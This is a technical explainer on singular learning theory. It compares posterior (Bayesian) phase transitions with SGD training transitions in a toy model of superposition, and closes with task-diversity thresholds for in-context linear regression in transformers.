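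The error thus changes sign from one model to another, and no general correction is available. Free energy comparisons among the 5-gon, the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon can use the exact coefficients, but any comparison involving a 4-gon has to rely on the estimates.

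## Which polygon the posterior favored

The 6-gon has a lower loss than the 5-gon but a higher learning coefficient, so the posterior should favor the 5-gon at small sample sizes and the 6-gon at large ones. Because theory gives exact values for both polygons, one can calculate the sample size at which the preference switches without sampling the posterior. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen and colleagues calculated it as 601, and they also sampled the posterior to see where the switch actually happens.

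### Sampling all the polygons at once

The SGLD chains that estimate a coefficient are meant to stay near one solution, but comparing solutions requires a sampler that moves freely among them and spends time near each in proportion to its posterior probability. Chen and colleagues used the No-U-Turn sampler, which treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape where more probable weights lie lower. The sampler gives the ball a random push, follows its path until it starts to double back, and takes a point on the path as the next sample. Each path requires computing many gradients on the whole dataset, which is practical for a network with 18 weights and biases.

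Each weight and bias had a standard normal prior. For each sample size, the team generated ten datasets and ran six chains on each from random starting points. They discarded the first 500 steps of each chain and kept every tenth of the next 5,000, which gave 3,000 samples per dataset.

They assigned each sample to a polygon by counting the corners of the smallest convex shape containing its six feature vectors, and then counting the positive biases. For example, a sample with five corners was a 5-gon if it had no positive biases and a 5⁺-gon if it had one. They averaged each polygon's share of the samples over the ten datasets. The clearest result is a switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between n = 600 and n = 700.

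Counting corners is a crude test because an irregular shape far from any critical point can also have five corners. Chen and colleagues therefore plotted the samples with t-SNE, a method that places similar points close together in the plane. They measured the distance between two samples by combining the number of biases that differed in sign with the difference between the weight matrices after rotating and renumbering the vectors, so copies of the same polygon in different orientations landed in the same cluster.

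They inspected samples from the clusters by eye. At n = 1,000, the largest cluster consisted of hexagons with biases near the optimal value. A smaller cluster held pentagons, some with a short sixth vector that a large negative bias kept inactive, and there were a few 5⁺-gons. Similar inspections found that the 5-gon was more common at n = 500 and the 6-gon at n = 700. The narrower range of 600 to 700 is based on the automatic counts.

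### Where 601 comes from

The calculation sets the two free energies equal and includes one lower-order term, which comes from the prior. A standard normal prior gives weights w a density proportional to exp(−½|w|²), where |w|² is the sum of the squares of all 18 parameters. This adds ½|w|² to a solution's free energy, which penalizes solutions far from the origin. The penalty is 6.37767 for the 6-gon and 3.62417 for the 5-gon, which has fewer and shorter vectors and smaller biases.

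The 6-gon's loss is lower by 0.02055, its coefficient is higher by 1.5 and its prior penalty is higher by 2.7535. The switch therefore comes where

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.7535.

At n = 601, the left side is 12.35. On the right, the coefficients contribute 9.60 and the prior 2.75, which also makes 12.35.

The same inputs give the following free energies. Only the differences within a row matter.

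| n | 5-gon | 6-gon | 5⁺-gon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 64.2 | 69.3 | 70.6 |
| 600 | 89.6 | 89.7 | 95.1 |
| 1,000 | 120.7 | 113.3 | 124.1 |

At n = 300, the 5-gon is about 170 times as probable as the 6-gon. The two are almost equally probable at n = 600, and at n = 1,000 the 6-gon is about 1,700 times as probable as the 5-gon.

The 5⁺-gon is never the most probable polygon. Its loss is lower than the 5-gon's, but by so little that it would overtake the 5-gon only at about n = 1,590, long after the 6-gon has passed both. The 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon have equal exact coefficients, so neither has an advantage in complexity. The 5⁺-gon's only advantage is a smaller prior penalty, which keeps it ahead of the 6-gon only until about n = 200. In the samples, 5⁺-gons coexisted with the two leading polygons, but at a much lower probability.

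### How much the coefficient contributed

No part of this calculation was fitted to the posterior samples, so its agreement with the observed range is a real test. But the coefficient is one of three inputs, and the other two could in principle account for most of the agreement. Recalculating the switch with different inputs gives an idea of how much each one matters.

| Inputs | Predicted switch |
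|---|---|
| Exact coefficients and the prior term | 601 |
| Exact coefficients, no prior term | 445 |
| Equal coefficients, with the prior term | 134 |
| Estimated coefficients, with the prior term | about 540 |

The third row gives the prediction from measuring complexity by parameter count, as the BIC does, since both polygons have the same number of parameters. The 6-gon would then trail only until n = 134, because of the prior. Without the prior term or a difference in learning coefficients, it would lead at every sample size. The difference in learning coefficients therefore accounts for most of the delay, at least within this formula.

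The prior's share is still substantial. Chen and colleagues estimate that the constant terms matter about a tenth as much as the coefficients in the transitions they study, but warn that the constant terms can still have a significant influence. For this transition, the ratio is 2.75 to 9.60, or more than a quarter.

Replacing the exact coefficients with estimates lowers the difference between them from 1.5 to 1.32 and moves the switch by only about 60 samples. The shift is this small partly by luck, because the spreads of the two estimates across single chains combine to give the difference a standard deviation of 1.03. Lowering or raising the difference by one standard deviation would put the switch at roughly 210 or 920 samples, respectively.

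This range reflects the spread among single chains, so it overstates the uncertainty of an average over several. If all ten chains for each polygon passed the screening, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.33 and the corresponding range would be about 430 to 650. Neither range includes error shared by all the chains, and the estimates for both polygons were too high. In a model without exact coefficients, a predicted critical sample size would have at least this much uncertainty.

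### Constants the calculation leaves out

Chen and colleagues write that the constant terms are not well understood, and they assume that the prior supplies the main part. For the 5-gon, the prior's part is only a lower bound, because the calculation sets the free bias of the left-out feature to zero. If a bias of −1 were typical, the penalty would rise by 0.5 and the switch would move to about 573.

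A smaller correction comes from counting the copies of each polygon. The hexagon has 120 copies, one for each cyclic order of its six labeled features. The pentagon has 144, because any of the six features can be left out and the other five have 24 cyclic orders. The extra copies lower the pentagon's free energy by 0.18 units relative to the hexagon's and delay the switch by about ten samples.

The curvature of the loss matters more. In the model with one weight and an excess loss of w², the free energy was ½ log n minus 0.57, and lower curvature makes the constant more negative. Moving one bias of the 6-gon by a small amount δ raises the loss by about 0.17δ², according to the closed loss formula. A direction this flat contributes ½ log n minus 1.46. The 6-gon has three more constrained directions than the 5-gon. If all three were this flat, their constants would total −4.4, more than cancelling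 the prior's 2.75, and the predicted switch would fall to about 350.

This illustration is rough, because the three extra directions need not have the same curvature as a bias, and the other directions also differ between the two polygons. But it shows that the omitted constants can be as large as the one the calculation includes, so 601 may be close to the observed range partly because errors cancel.

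Chance differences between datasets also limit the precision of the test. The calculation uses the average loss over all possible inputs, but the posterior depends on the loss on the n inputs drawn. For a single input, the difference between the two polygons' squared errors has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.17. Most of this variation comes from the one input in six on which the pentagon's missing feature is active. Over 600 inputs, the total difference has a standard deviation of about 4.2 units of free energy.

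Near the switch, the free energy gap changes by 0.018 with each additional sample, so a variation of 4.2 units moves the switch by about 230 samples in either direction between datasets. Averaging over ten datasets reduces this to about 75. A prediction of 550 or 750 would have fitted the observations almost as well as 601. The same variation may explain why pentagons still formed a visible cluster at n = 1,000, although they are 1,700 times less probable than hexagons there according to the table.

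### A missing factor of one half

There is also an inconsistency in the paper's definitions. The printed probability model is

p(x|w) ∝ exp(−½ |x − f(x, w)|²),

where f(x, w) is the network's output. The negative log-likelihood of an input is then half the squared error, plus a constant. The loss L that Chen and colleagues use in the free energy is the whole squared error. They describe the step from one to the other as dropping terms that don't depend on the weights, but the factor of ½ multiplies a term that does.

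With the factor included, the loss difference halves to 0.010275 and the condition becomes

0.010275n = 1.5 log n + 2.7535,

which gives n ≈ 1,317. At n = 1,000 the 5-gon would still be about 17 times as probable as the 6-gon, whereas the samples at that size were mostly hexagons.

Which prediction applies depends on which likelihood the sampler used. The appendix on the sampling experiment refers back to the printed model, which includes the ½. If the code used that model, the switch occurred at about half the sample size that the formula gives. If the code used the whole squared error, the reported agreement stands. The paper doesn't reconcile the two, and no later comment by its authors has settled the question. The reproduction by Neubauer and Assis doesn't help, because they report training runs but no posterior sampling.

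The observed switch could be consistent with either convention. The data enter the average posterior only through n times the loss, so in a calculation that included the curvature, halving the loss would double the critical sample size. The rough estimate of 350 would become about 700, at the edge of the observed range. The posterior would still be predicted to favor the simpler polygon first and the more accurate one later, but the match with 601 would be a coincidence.

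### Four and five features

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with four and with five features, still in two hidden dimensions. Because a square can store four features without loss and a triangle can't, they predicted that the 4-gon would dominate at every sample size, and it did at every size they tested.

The standard 4-gon has zero loss, but at very small n it should be less probable than a 4-gon with one vertex switched off, which has a higher loss, 1/12, but a lower coefficient. Using the lowest coefficient that theory allows for each, 4 for the standard 4-gon and 3 for the variant, the free energy formula predicts that the standard 4-gon becomes more probable at about n = 54. The formula is an approximation and isn't very reliable at such a small sample size.

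Five features make a better test because, of the two leading solutions, the one with the lower loss is more complex. The 5-gon has a loss of 0.01583 and a coefficient of 7, while the 4-gon has a loss of 0.06667 and a coefficient that ranges from 4 to 5.5 across the regions around it. Both the theoretical and the sampled curves switch from the 4-gon to the 5-gon as n grows. The range in the 4-gon's coefficient makes the predicted location of the switch less definite than for six features. With the prior term included, it falls anywhere from about n = 190 to about n = 380. The lowest coefficient gives the latest switch, and it should matter most at large n because the region it describes then contains most of the probability near the 4-gon.

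The theory also correctly predicted that the 4⁺-gon would never dominate, although its loss is 0.01 lower than the standard 4-gon's. Its learning coefficient is higher by 1 in each region, so it would overtake the 4-gon only at about n = 650, when the posterior already favors the 5-gon over both. Ranking by loss alone would place the 4⁺-gon above the 4-gon at every sample size.

The 4-gons needed a different classification rule because the standard 4-gon has biases of exactly zero, so even a tiny change can make one positive and make the sample look like a plus variant. With four features, the team therefore ignored the signs of the biases. With five features, they counted a sample as a 4⁺-gon only if it had four corners and every feature with a positive bias had a vector shorter than 0.5. They also checked these assignments with t-SNE clusters.

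### Too few samples and too many

Below about n = 400, the six-feature experiment becomes hard to interpret. The posterior is so spread out that many samples lie far from every critical point, and the classification can easily assign a sample near the boundary between two regions to the wrong one. Solutions with higher loss also begin to take up a noticeable share of the posterior, including the 4-gons with switched-off vertices, which the classification doesn't separate from the rest. Critical points outside the catalogue could also appear. With estimated coefficients for the squares, the formula predicts a switch from the 4-gon to the 5-gon at about n = 260, but Chen and colleagues advise against giving much weight to any match between the theoretical and sampled curves in this range.

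At large n, the posterior is hard to sample. As data accumulate, it concentrates around each polygon, and chains rarely cross the improbable weights between them. To detect this, the team plotted the loss and the assigned polygon along every chain. A chain that stays in a narrow band of loss, or never visits a polygon that the other chains visit, has failed to mix. They found neither sign in the runs used for the reported curves. In one of the runs at n = 1,000, every chain still visited polygons other than the dominant 6-gon.

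At n = 4,000 the chains did not sample the posterior accurately. Most started near the 5⁺-gon and rarely left, and only one of them moved to the 6-gon. The proportion of hexagons in the samples therefore depended mainly on how many chains had started near the 6-gon. At this sample size, the formula gives the 6-gon a free energy about 52 units lower than that of the 5⁺-gon, so most chains were stuck at a solution with a negligible share of the posterior.

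## Which polygon gradient descent reached

Chen and colleagues also trained the six-feature network with SGD to see whether training passes through the same polygons as the posterior, in the same order. SGD stops at the same polygons, and each one it moves to has a lower loss and a higher estimated coefficient than the last. But nearly any route to lower loss would have shown that pattern, and no run made the posterior's main switch, from the 5-gon to the 6-gon.

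### Two sets of runs

In the first experiment, each run had 1,000 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs. The network started at a 4-gon with added Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.01) and trained for 4,500 epochs in batches of 20 inputs, or 225,000 steps, at a learning rate of 0.005. The team chose this start so that runs would pass through high-loss polygons early, which makes transitions easier to observe. Some runs stopped at polygons with more than twice the loss of the standard 4-gon, so the starting 4-gons presumably included variants with switched-off vertices.

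Only about a quarter of the 30 random seeds produced a transition. The team estimated the learning coefficient at the current weights every 30 epochs and smoothed the estimates over six measurements, so they could date a jump in the estimate λ̂ only to within about 180 epochs.

The second experiment had 400 runs of 5,000 epochs, again with 1,000 training inputs. Each run started at a random draw from the posterior for n = 100, which is spread widely over weight space. The runs spent most of their time on plateaus, where the loss hardly changes, and the plateau losses matched those of the catalogued polygons.

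Chen and colleagues count a move between two polygons as a single dynamical transition only if the run doesn't stop at a third polygon in between. They list eight such transitions, which form four chains. The coefficients below come from the hand-tuned sampler, not from the training runs.

| Chain | Loss | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 0.271 → 0.222 | 1.62 → 1.69 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 0.264 → 0.215 → 0.167 | 1.90 → 2.10 → 2.99 |
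| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 0.208 → 0.160 → 0.111 | 2.60 → 3.39 → 5.30 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺ | 0.153 → 0.104 → 0.069 → 0.062 | 4.10 → 5.76 → 7.71 → 9.91 |

Some of these transitions are better supported than others. Four of the eight individual runs plotted in the paper include the move from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon, but none shows the move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, which appears only in the list of transitions.

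### From 4⁺⁺⁻ to 5⁺

The longest chain begins at the 4⁺⁺⁻-gon, which stores three features at the corners of a square. The feature at the fourth corner is switched off, and the model always outputs the average value, 1/12, for each of the two left-out features.

In the move to the 4⁺-gon, one of these two constant features gains a vector in the vacant corner and its bias falls to zero, so the network now stores four features. The other constant feature then becomes a fifth vertex, which turns the square into a pentagon. The angle between adjacent vectors shrinks from 90 to 72 degrees, the vectors lengthen, and their biases become negative. In the last move, to the 5⁺-gon, the output of the one remaining feature rises from zero to 1/12.

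The loss falls because the network reconstructs more of its input, and λ rises because doing so requires more of the weights to have precise values.

In all six moves between squares, one plus and one minus disappear together, which lowers the loss by 7/144, or about 0.049. The ReLU may explain why a constant feature fills the gap while the switched-off feature stays off. A switched-off output is zero for every input, and a small change to its bias leaves it at zero, so the gradient is exactly zero. SGD noise can't move the bias either, because it comes from small-batch gradients, which are also zero. A constant feature's output is always on, so its weights and bias continue to receive gradients.

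By the same reasoning, the move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon is puzzling. If the chain is a single run, the sixth feature is the one that was switched off at the start. Plain SGD could raise its bias only if the feature still responded to its own input, which a fully silent feature doesn't. The paper doesn't explain how this move happened.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues propose that every dynamical transition in neural network training has a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions, which they call its Bayesian antecedent. They do not claim the converse, so the posterior may switch between two solutions without SGD ever moving between them. In a Bayesian transition, the two solutions must swap places in the posterior's ranking at some n, but neither has to be at the top.

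The argument starts from critical points that matter in both settings, because the posterior concentrates around them and gradient descent slows down near them. A dynamical transition lowers the loss, so if the constants are equal, a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions requires the learning coefficient to rise. The estimated coefficient λ̂ rises in all eight listed transitions.

They also compared free energy curves that included the prior term. If a curve relied on an estimated coefficient, they drew it as a band extending one standard deviation to either side. By this analysis, six of the eight transitions have antecedents. They call the other two, 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ and 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻, inconclusive.

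For 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻, the estimated coefficients differ by 0.07, but each has a spread of about 0.9, so even the sign of the difference is uncertain. The formula puts the swap at about n = 14, and without the prior term the curves never cross for n above 1. For 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻, the coefficients differ by 0.20 and the formula puts the swap at about n = 23. The formula was derived for large n, so it can't be trusted at either sample size.

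### A test that is hard to fail

The rise in λ̂ is weaker evidence than it looks, because in 151 of the 153 pairs that the 18 polygons form, the polygon with the lower loss has the higher λ̂. In one exception, the 4⁻⁻-gon has a lower loss than the 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻-gon but also a lower estimate (1.69 against 1.90). In the other, the 6-gon has a lower loss than the 5⁺-gon but also a lower estimate (9.03 against 9.91), although their exact coefficients are equal.

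If SGD's eight moves were drawn at random from the pairs of polygons in which the second has lower loss, regardless of complexity, all eight would still raise λ̂ about 90 percent of the time. The pattern of falling loss and rising λ̂, which the authors call "opposing staircases", therefore mainly reflects the polygons themselves. The hypothesis would have lost support if the pattern had not appeared, but the pattern is weak evidence about what determines which lower-loss polygon SGD reaches.

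Similar sequences also have explanations that don't involve a posterior. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, earlier work on deep linear networks found that gradient descent moves past a series of saddle points (critical points from which the loss falls in some directions) and learns the largest components of the data first. Complexity also grows during training in those networks, but the order comes from how fast gradient descent learns each component.

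### Critical sample sizes in order

A stricter test compares the sample sizes at which the predicted swaps occur. If training passes through solutions in the order the posterior would adopt them as data accumulate, these critical sample sizes must increase along the chain. If they don't increase across three consecutive solutions, the middle one is never the most probable of the three. Chen and colleagues derive an equivalent condition, ignoring the constants, that the downward path on a graph of loss against λ must become less steep with each transition.

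For 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺, the loss falls by 0.0486, the estimated coefficient rises by 1.664 and the prior penalty rises by 0.497. The swap comes where

0.0486n = 1.664 log n + 0.497,

which gives n ≈ 190, or about 177 without the prior term. For 4⁺ → 5, Chen and colleagues use a rounded difference of 2 between the estimated coefficients and get n ≈ 380. Replacing the 5-gon's estimate with its exact coefficient of 7 lowers this to about 237. For 5 → 5⁺, both coefficients are known exactly, and the swap comes at n ≈ 1,590.

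The three values are in the right order. The other two chains with more than one transition also pass, with critical sample sizes of about 23 and 94 for the chain ending at the 4⁻-gon, and 82 and 222 for the one ending at the standard 4-gon. This test is easier to fail than the first. A run that continued from the 5⁺-gon to the 6-gon would have failed it, because the 6-gon overtakes the 5⁺-gon at about n = 200, far below the n at which the 5⁺-gon overtakes the 5-gon.

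Even so, the order of the first two transitions in the longest chain is sensitive to error in the 4⁺-gon's coefficient. With the exact coefficient for the 5-gon, raising the 4⁺-gon's coefficient by 0.15 would make both transitions happen at about n = 210, and raising it further would reverse them. With the 5-gon's estimated coefficient, the increase needed is about 0.55. Both increases are smaller than the spread of the 4⁺-gon's estimate across single chains, which was 1.53. The later 5 → 5⁺ transition is the only one clearly separated from the others.

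### The posterior at 1,000 samples

The test of order lets the sample size n vary, but every SGD run had 1,000 training inputs. The next table shows what the posterior favors at n = 1,000 by giving the free energies along the longest chain. It uses exact coefficients for the pentagons.

| Polygon | Overtakes the previous one at | Free energy at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻ | – | 182.6 |
| 4⁺ | about 190 | 146.0 |
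| 5 | about 240 to 380 | 120.7 |
| 5⁺ | about 1,590 | 124.1 |

The moves to the 4⁺-gon and the 5-gon lower the free energy by a wide margin, but the move to the 5⁺-gon raises it by 3.4. SGD therefore moved from the 5-gon to a polygon that is about 30 times less probable, according to the formula. The 6-gon has a free energy of 113.3, which makes it about 50,000 times as probable as the 5⁺-gon. Most posterior samples at n = 1,000 were hexagons, but no SGD run went from the 5-gon to the 6-gon.

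The hypothesis isn't refuted, because it allows the antecedent to occur at any n. The 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon do swap places, but only with more data than the run had, and by then the 6-gon is far ahead of both. Because the hypothesis allows any n, it can't be used to predict what a run with 1,000 inputs will do next.

Chen and colleagues reply that a Bayesian transition may have no dynamical counterpart if the two solutions are far apart or if weights with high loss separate them. They add that SGD may be able to move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, but with low probability at each step.

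The geometry supports this reply. At the 5⁺-gon, the loss rises in every direction except rotation, so a run there would have to increase its loss before it could reach the 6-gon. At the 5-gon, the obstacle is the silent sixth feature, whose bias can change without affecting the loss. A posterior sampler moves freely along such flat directions because it adds random noise to every parameter. SGD doesn't update a silent feature, so the probability of growing a sixth vertex is zero as long as the feature stays fully silent.

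However, if the reply is right that barriers and vanishing gradients determine which transitions can happen, then comparing the free energies of two solutions isn't enough to predict which one training reaches.

### A replication with 4,000 runs

Neubauer and Assis repeated the training experiments on a larger scale, in a post that appears to date from 2025 or early 2026. They varied the sparsity, which controls how often features beyond the first are active. At sparsity 1, each input has exactly one active feature, while at 0.426, the lowest value they tried, several features are usually active together. At each of ten sparsities, they ran 200 seeds from a 4-gon with random noise and 200 from the √2 hexagon, which reconstructs their sparsest data perfectly, for 4,000 runs in total.

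At a given sparsity, solutions with lower loss tended to have higher λ̂, and runs clustered at a few distinct loss levels. This reproduces the general pattern that Chen and colleagues found and extends it to denser data. Like theirs, this result is open to the objection that it compares solutions with one another, not training trajectories.

In the replication, hexagons had the lowest loss at every sparsity from 0.964 to 1, but runs that began at a noisy 4-gon seldom reached a hexagon. At sparsity 0.993, one of these runs stayed at its 4-gon, while another moved to a 5-gon and left the sixth vector close to zero.

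Many of the runs from noisy 4-gons also had one or more "dead" features. Neubauer and Assis found that a feature that started with a short vector and a large negative bias tended to stay that way throughout training, as expected from its zero gradient. They consider these dead features the main reason these runs ended with a higher loss on average than runs from the hexagon.

A rough calculation shows that the posterior would put almost all of its probability on the √2 hexagon, not where these runs ended, even with the largest possible penalty for complexity. At sparsity 1, active features always equal 1, so a network with one dead feature makes a squared error of 1 on about one input in six. Over the 1,024 training inputs, this adds about 171 to its free energy. The hexagon has no error. Its learning coefficient can't exceed 9, half the number of parameters, so its complexity adds at most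 9 × log 1,024, or about 62. A standard normal prior would add 9, for a total of at most about 71.

The starting point also affected the outcome on denser data. At sparsity 0.811, runs that started at the hexagon ended at 4-gons, and the two that Neubauer and Assis show ended with different losses. Some runs that started at 4-gons changed little. The posterior doesn't depend on where a run starts, so it can't account for such differences between runs on the same kind of data.

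Neubauer reports from a few extra runs that hexagons would have been more common with a step size of 0.05, ten times the value used in the main experiments. The larger steps may have had this effect only because they amount to more training over the same number of steps.

According to the published settings, each batch in these runs contained the whole training set, unlike in the runs of Chen and colleagues. The method was therefore ordinary gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Without random batches, a run has no noise to push it over a barrier, so the rarity of hexagons here does not directly measure how often noisy SGD would find them.

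### Why training time is not sample size

A Bayesian transition requires n to grow, but n stays constant during an SGD run on a fixed dataset. Chen and colleagues' runs passed over the same 1,000 inputs 4,500 times, which does not produce 4.5 million independent samples.

The two descriptions also concern different objects. Cullen and colleagues show that the free energy of the posterior equals the average total loss under the posterior plus a measure of how far the posterior has moved from the prior. Both terms describe a probability distribution over weights, whereas a training run is at one point at a time. A run that goes from a square to a pentagon may just be taking time to reach lower loss, with no change in which polygon has the higher posterior probability.

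A more limited connection between SGD and the posterior comes from Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*. They model the late part of training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the pores are regions of low loss. In this model, the distance that the weights travel in time t grows like

t^(d/(2λ)),

where d, the spectral dimension, describes how quickly SGD reaches new parts of the region. If d = 4, the distance grows like the square root of time when λ = 4, and like the fourth root when λ = 8. Training 16 times as long then takes the weights four times as far in the first case but only twice as far in the second. With d fixed, a higher learning coefficient therefore means slower movement.

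If SGD settles into a steady state around a solution, then in the model the probability of weights there is proportional to exp(−L/D), where D is a diffusion coefficient and a friction constant is set to 1. The posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−nL), so 1/D plays the role of n. The value of 1/D depends on how SGD moves through the region, not on the number of samples in the dataset. The result is a tempered posterior, in which the data have more or less weight than usual, and it favors places that SGD can easily reach.

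The derivation assumes large batches and a roughly constant learning coefficient within the region. The second assumption tends to fail during a transition. In the ICLR version, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) limit the result to plain SGD and to cases where a steady state exists. Their theory describes how SGD spreads around one polygon. It supports the idea that accessibility matters, but it doesn't predict which polygon comes next.

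Lakkapragada tried to predict the timing of transitions directly with a rule from chemistry, hypothesizing that the logarithm of the time between two transitions varies linearly with the change in free energy. In 60 training runs of the toy model, the fitted line sloped upward when the method for detecting transitions smoothed the loss curve first, and downward with a cruder method that didn't. Lakkapragada judged the test inconclusive. The chemical rule also depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which can't be determined from the difference between their free energies. Lakkapragada leaves measuring such barriers to future work.

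The most recent extension is to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) replace the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. They prove that a generalized posterior over the agent's policies has the same kind of tradeoff between regret and λ. They call the link between the Bayesian theory and SGD training conjectural.

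In their experiment, an agent had to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region by a fixed route that passed through the cheese where possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. Regret fell sharply and λ̂ rose at each transition. As with the polygons, how much we can infer about training from this depends on whether the agent could have moved to other policies with lower regret but no higher coefficient.

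## Two ways to do regression from examples in a prompt

The polygons are variations on one way of storing features, but a transformer trained on regression problems can learn two quite different methods. One works for new problems, and the other works only for the problems in its training data.

Each problem starts with a hidden task vector t, a list of D numbers. Each input x is another list of D numbers, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and its label is

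y = t·x + noise,

where the noise has variance σ². The transformer reads x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, and predicts each label from the pairs before it. Its weights stay fixed while it reads, so it has to infer t from the prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. The training loss is the squared error averaged over all predictions in a sequence.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) limited training to a fixed set of M task vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution, where M is the task diversity. Each training sequence uses one of the M tasks, with new inputs and new noise. The sequences never repeat, so a network can memorize only the task vectors.

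### The two formulas

Both methods estimate the task vector and then predict t̂·x. The memorizing solution, or dMMSE (for discrete minimum mean squared error), averages the M training tasks:

t̂ = p₁t₁ + … + p_M t_M, with p_m proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − t_m·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

The sum over j covers the pairs in the prompt so far, and the weights p_m add up to 1. A task that fits the labels badly gets a weight near zero.

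The ridge solution is least squares with a pull toward zero:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The rows of X are the inputs so far, y is the list of their labels, and I is the identity matrix. The training tasks don't appear in this formula.

The best estimate of t under squared error is its average given the prompt. If t is equally likely to be any of the M training tasks, that average is the memorizing solution, which therefore has the lowest possible training loss for every finite M. If t comes from a standard normal distribution, as it does when training never reuses a task, the best estimate is the ridge solution. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that the memorizing estimate for a given prompt converges to the ridge estimate as M grows. The ridge solution is therefore nearly optimal on the training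 tasks when M is large, but not exactly optimal for any finite M.

Both formulas are Bayesian calculations about t. The learning coefficient matters for a different posterior, the one over the network's weights. "Non-Bayesian" in the 2023 title describes a network that does not make the best use of the M tasks in its training data. The posterior over weights could still favor such a network.

### A case in one dimension

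Suppose D = 1, the training tasks are +1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.125. The prompt contains one example, x = 1 and y = 0.5. The task +1 has an error of 0.5 on this example, so its weight is proportional to exp(−0.25/0.25) = e⁻¹. The task −1 has an error of 1.5, so its weight is proportional to e⁻⁹. After normalization the weights are 0.9997 and 0.0003, and the memorizing estimate is about 0.999. The ridge estimate is 0.5/(1 + 0.125) = 0.444. For a new input x = 2, the memorizing estimate gives a prediction of 2.00 and the ridge estimate gives 0.89.

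Nine more copies of the same example would move the ridge estimate to 0.494 and leave the memorizing estimate at 1. If the hidden task is 0.5, extra examples improve only the ridge estimate.

The next table gives the expected squared error of each estimate after one example at x = 1.

| Source of the hidden task | Memorizing | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1, equally likely | 0.007 | 0.111 |
| Standard normal distribution | 0.41 | 0.111 |

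The ridge error is the same in both rows because both sources have mean 0 and variance 1. The memorizing solution has much lower error than ridge on the two tasks it memorized and much higher error on others.

### The task diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on problems with D = 8, 16 examples per prompt and a noise variance of 0.25. They varied M up to 2²⁰, about a million. A standard run took 500,000 steps with 256 new sequences per step, or 128 million sequences. They measured how far each network's predictions were from those of the two formulas.

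Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks matched the memorizing solution and did badly on new tasks. Networks trained on more tasks moved toward the ridge solution, and did so with far fewer tasks than the memorizing solution needs to converge to it. These networks did better than the memorizing solution on new tasks but worse on the training tasks.

One possible reason is that the networks hadn't trained long enough to learn thousands of task vectors. In that case, more data from the same tasks should push them toward memorizing. The team tested this with batches of 512 and 1,024 sequences, and by doubling the number of training steps. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, more data moved the networks away from the ridge solution. With 32,768 or more, it moved them closer to the ridge solution, even though the memorizing solution still had a lower training loss. The task diversity threshold is the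 point between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks where the effect of more data reverses. A standard run near the threshold includes about 4,000 to 8,000 sequences per task.

For a smaller, four-layer network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. It stayed in that range when the team trained for two million steps of 512 sequences each, or about a billion sequences. They acknowledge that this run was still finite and that its learning rate decayed. A network that would leave the ridge solution only much later would have given the same result.

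The threshold rose only from about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ as D went from 8 to 32. Making the small network deeper or wider raised the threshold, and weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered it. Both effects would make sense if the memorizing solution were the more complex of the two, since it would then be harder to reach with a small or heavily penalized network. But neither network size nor weight size measures λ.

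Some evidence also suggests that the two solutions lie in separate valleys. The team measured the loss along a straight line through weight space from a network trained on a limited set of tasks to one trained on unlimited tasks. The loss rose steeply along the way when the first network had trained on fewer than 2¹³ tasks. Networks trained with large M were in the same valley as the network trained on unlimited tasks.

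### Generalizing first and forgetting later

Below the threshold, the four-layer networks first approached the ridge solution and then moved away from it. For M up to 1,024 tasks, the training step at which they came closest grew roughly as M^0.47, so quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubled it. Above 1,024 tasks, the networks were still approaching the ridge solution when training ended, although this rule predicts that they would have started moving away by then.

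Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, studied this reversal at about the same time and called it forgetting. They used the same regression problem, with D = 8 and the same noise, and trained a separate transformer for each number of tasks, in powers of two from 2 to 2²⁰. They sorted the runs by their loss on new tasks.

| Number of tasks | Loss on new tasks during training |
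|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | stays high |
| 16 to 64 | improves somewhat and doesn't worsen again |
| 128 to 2,048 | reaches the ridge solution's loss, then worsens |
| 4,096 or more | reaches the ridge solution's loss and stays there |

In the third group, when the loss on new tasks was lowest, it equaled the loss on training tasks, as expected from a network that treats all tasks alike. By the end of training, these networks were between the two formulas, so they had not fully moved to the memorizing solution.

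The upper limit of 2,048 tasks may therefore depend on the length of the run. Panwar and colleagues used 32 million sequences in their standard run, a quarter as many as in the standard run of the threshold experiments, where networks were still moving toward the memorizing solution at 16,384 tasks. Forgetting itself seems robust. It persisted when the training settings changed, became stronger with larger D, and also appeared in their experiments with other families of functions.

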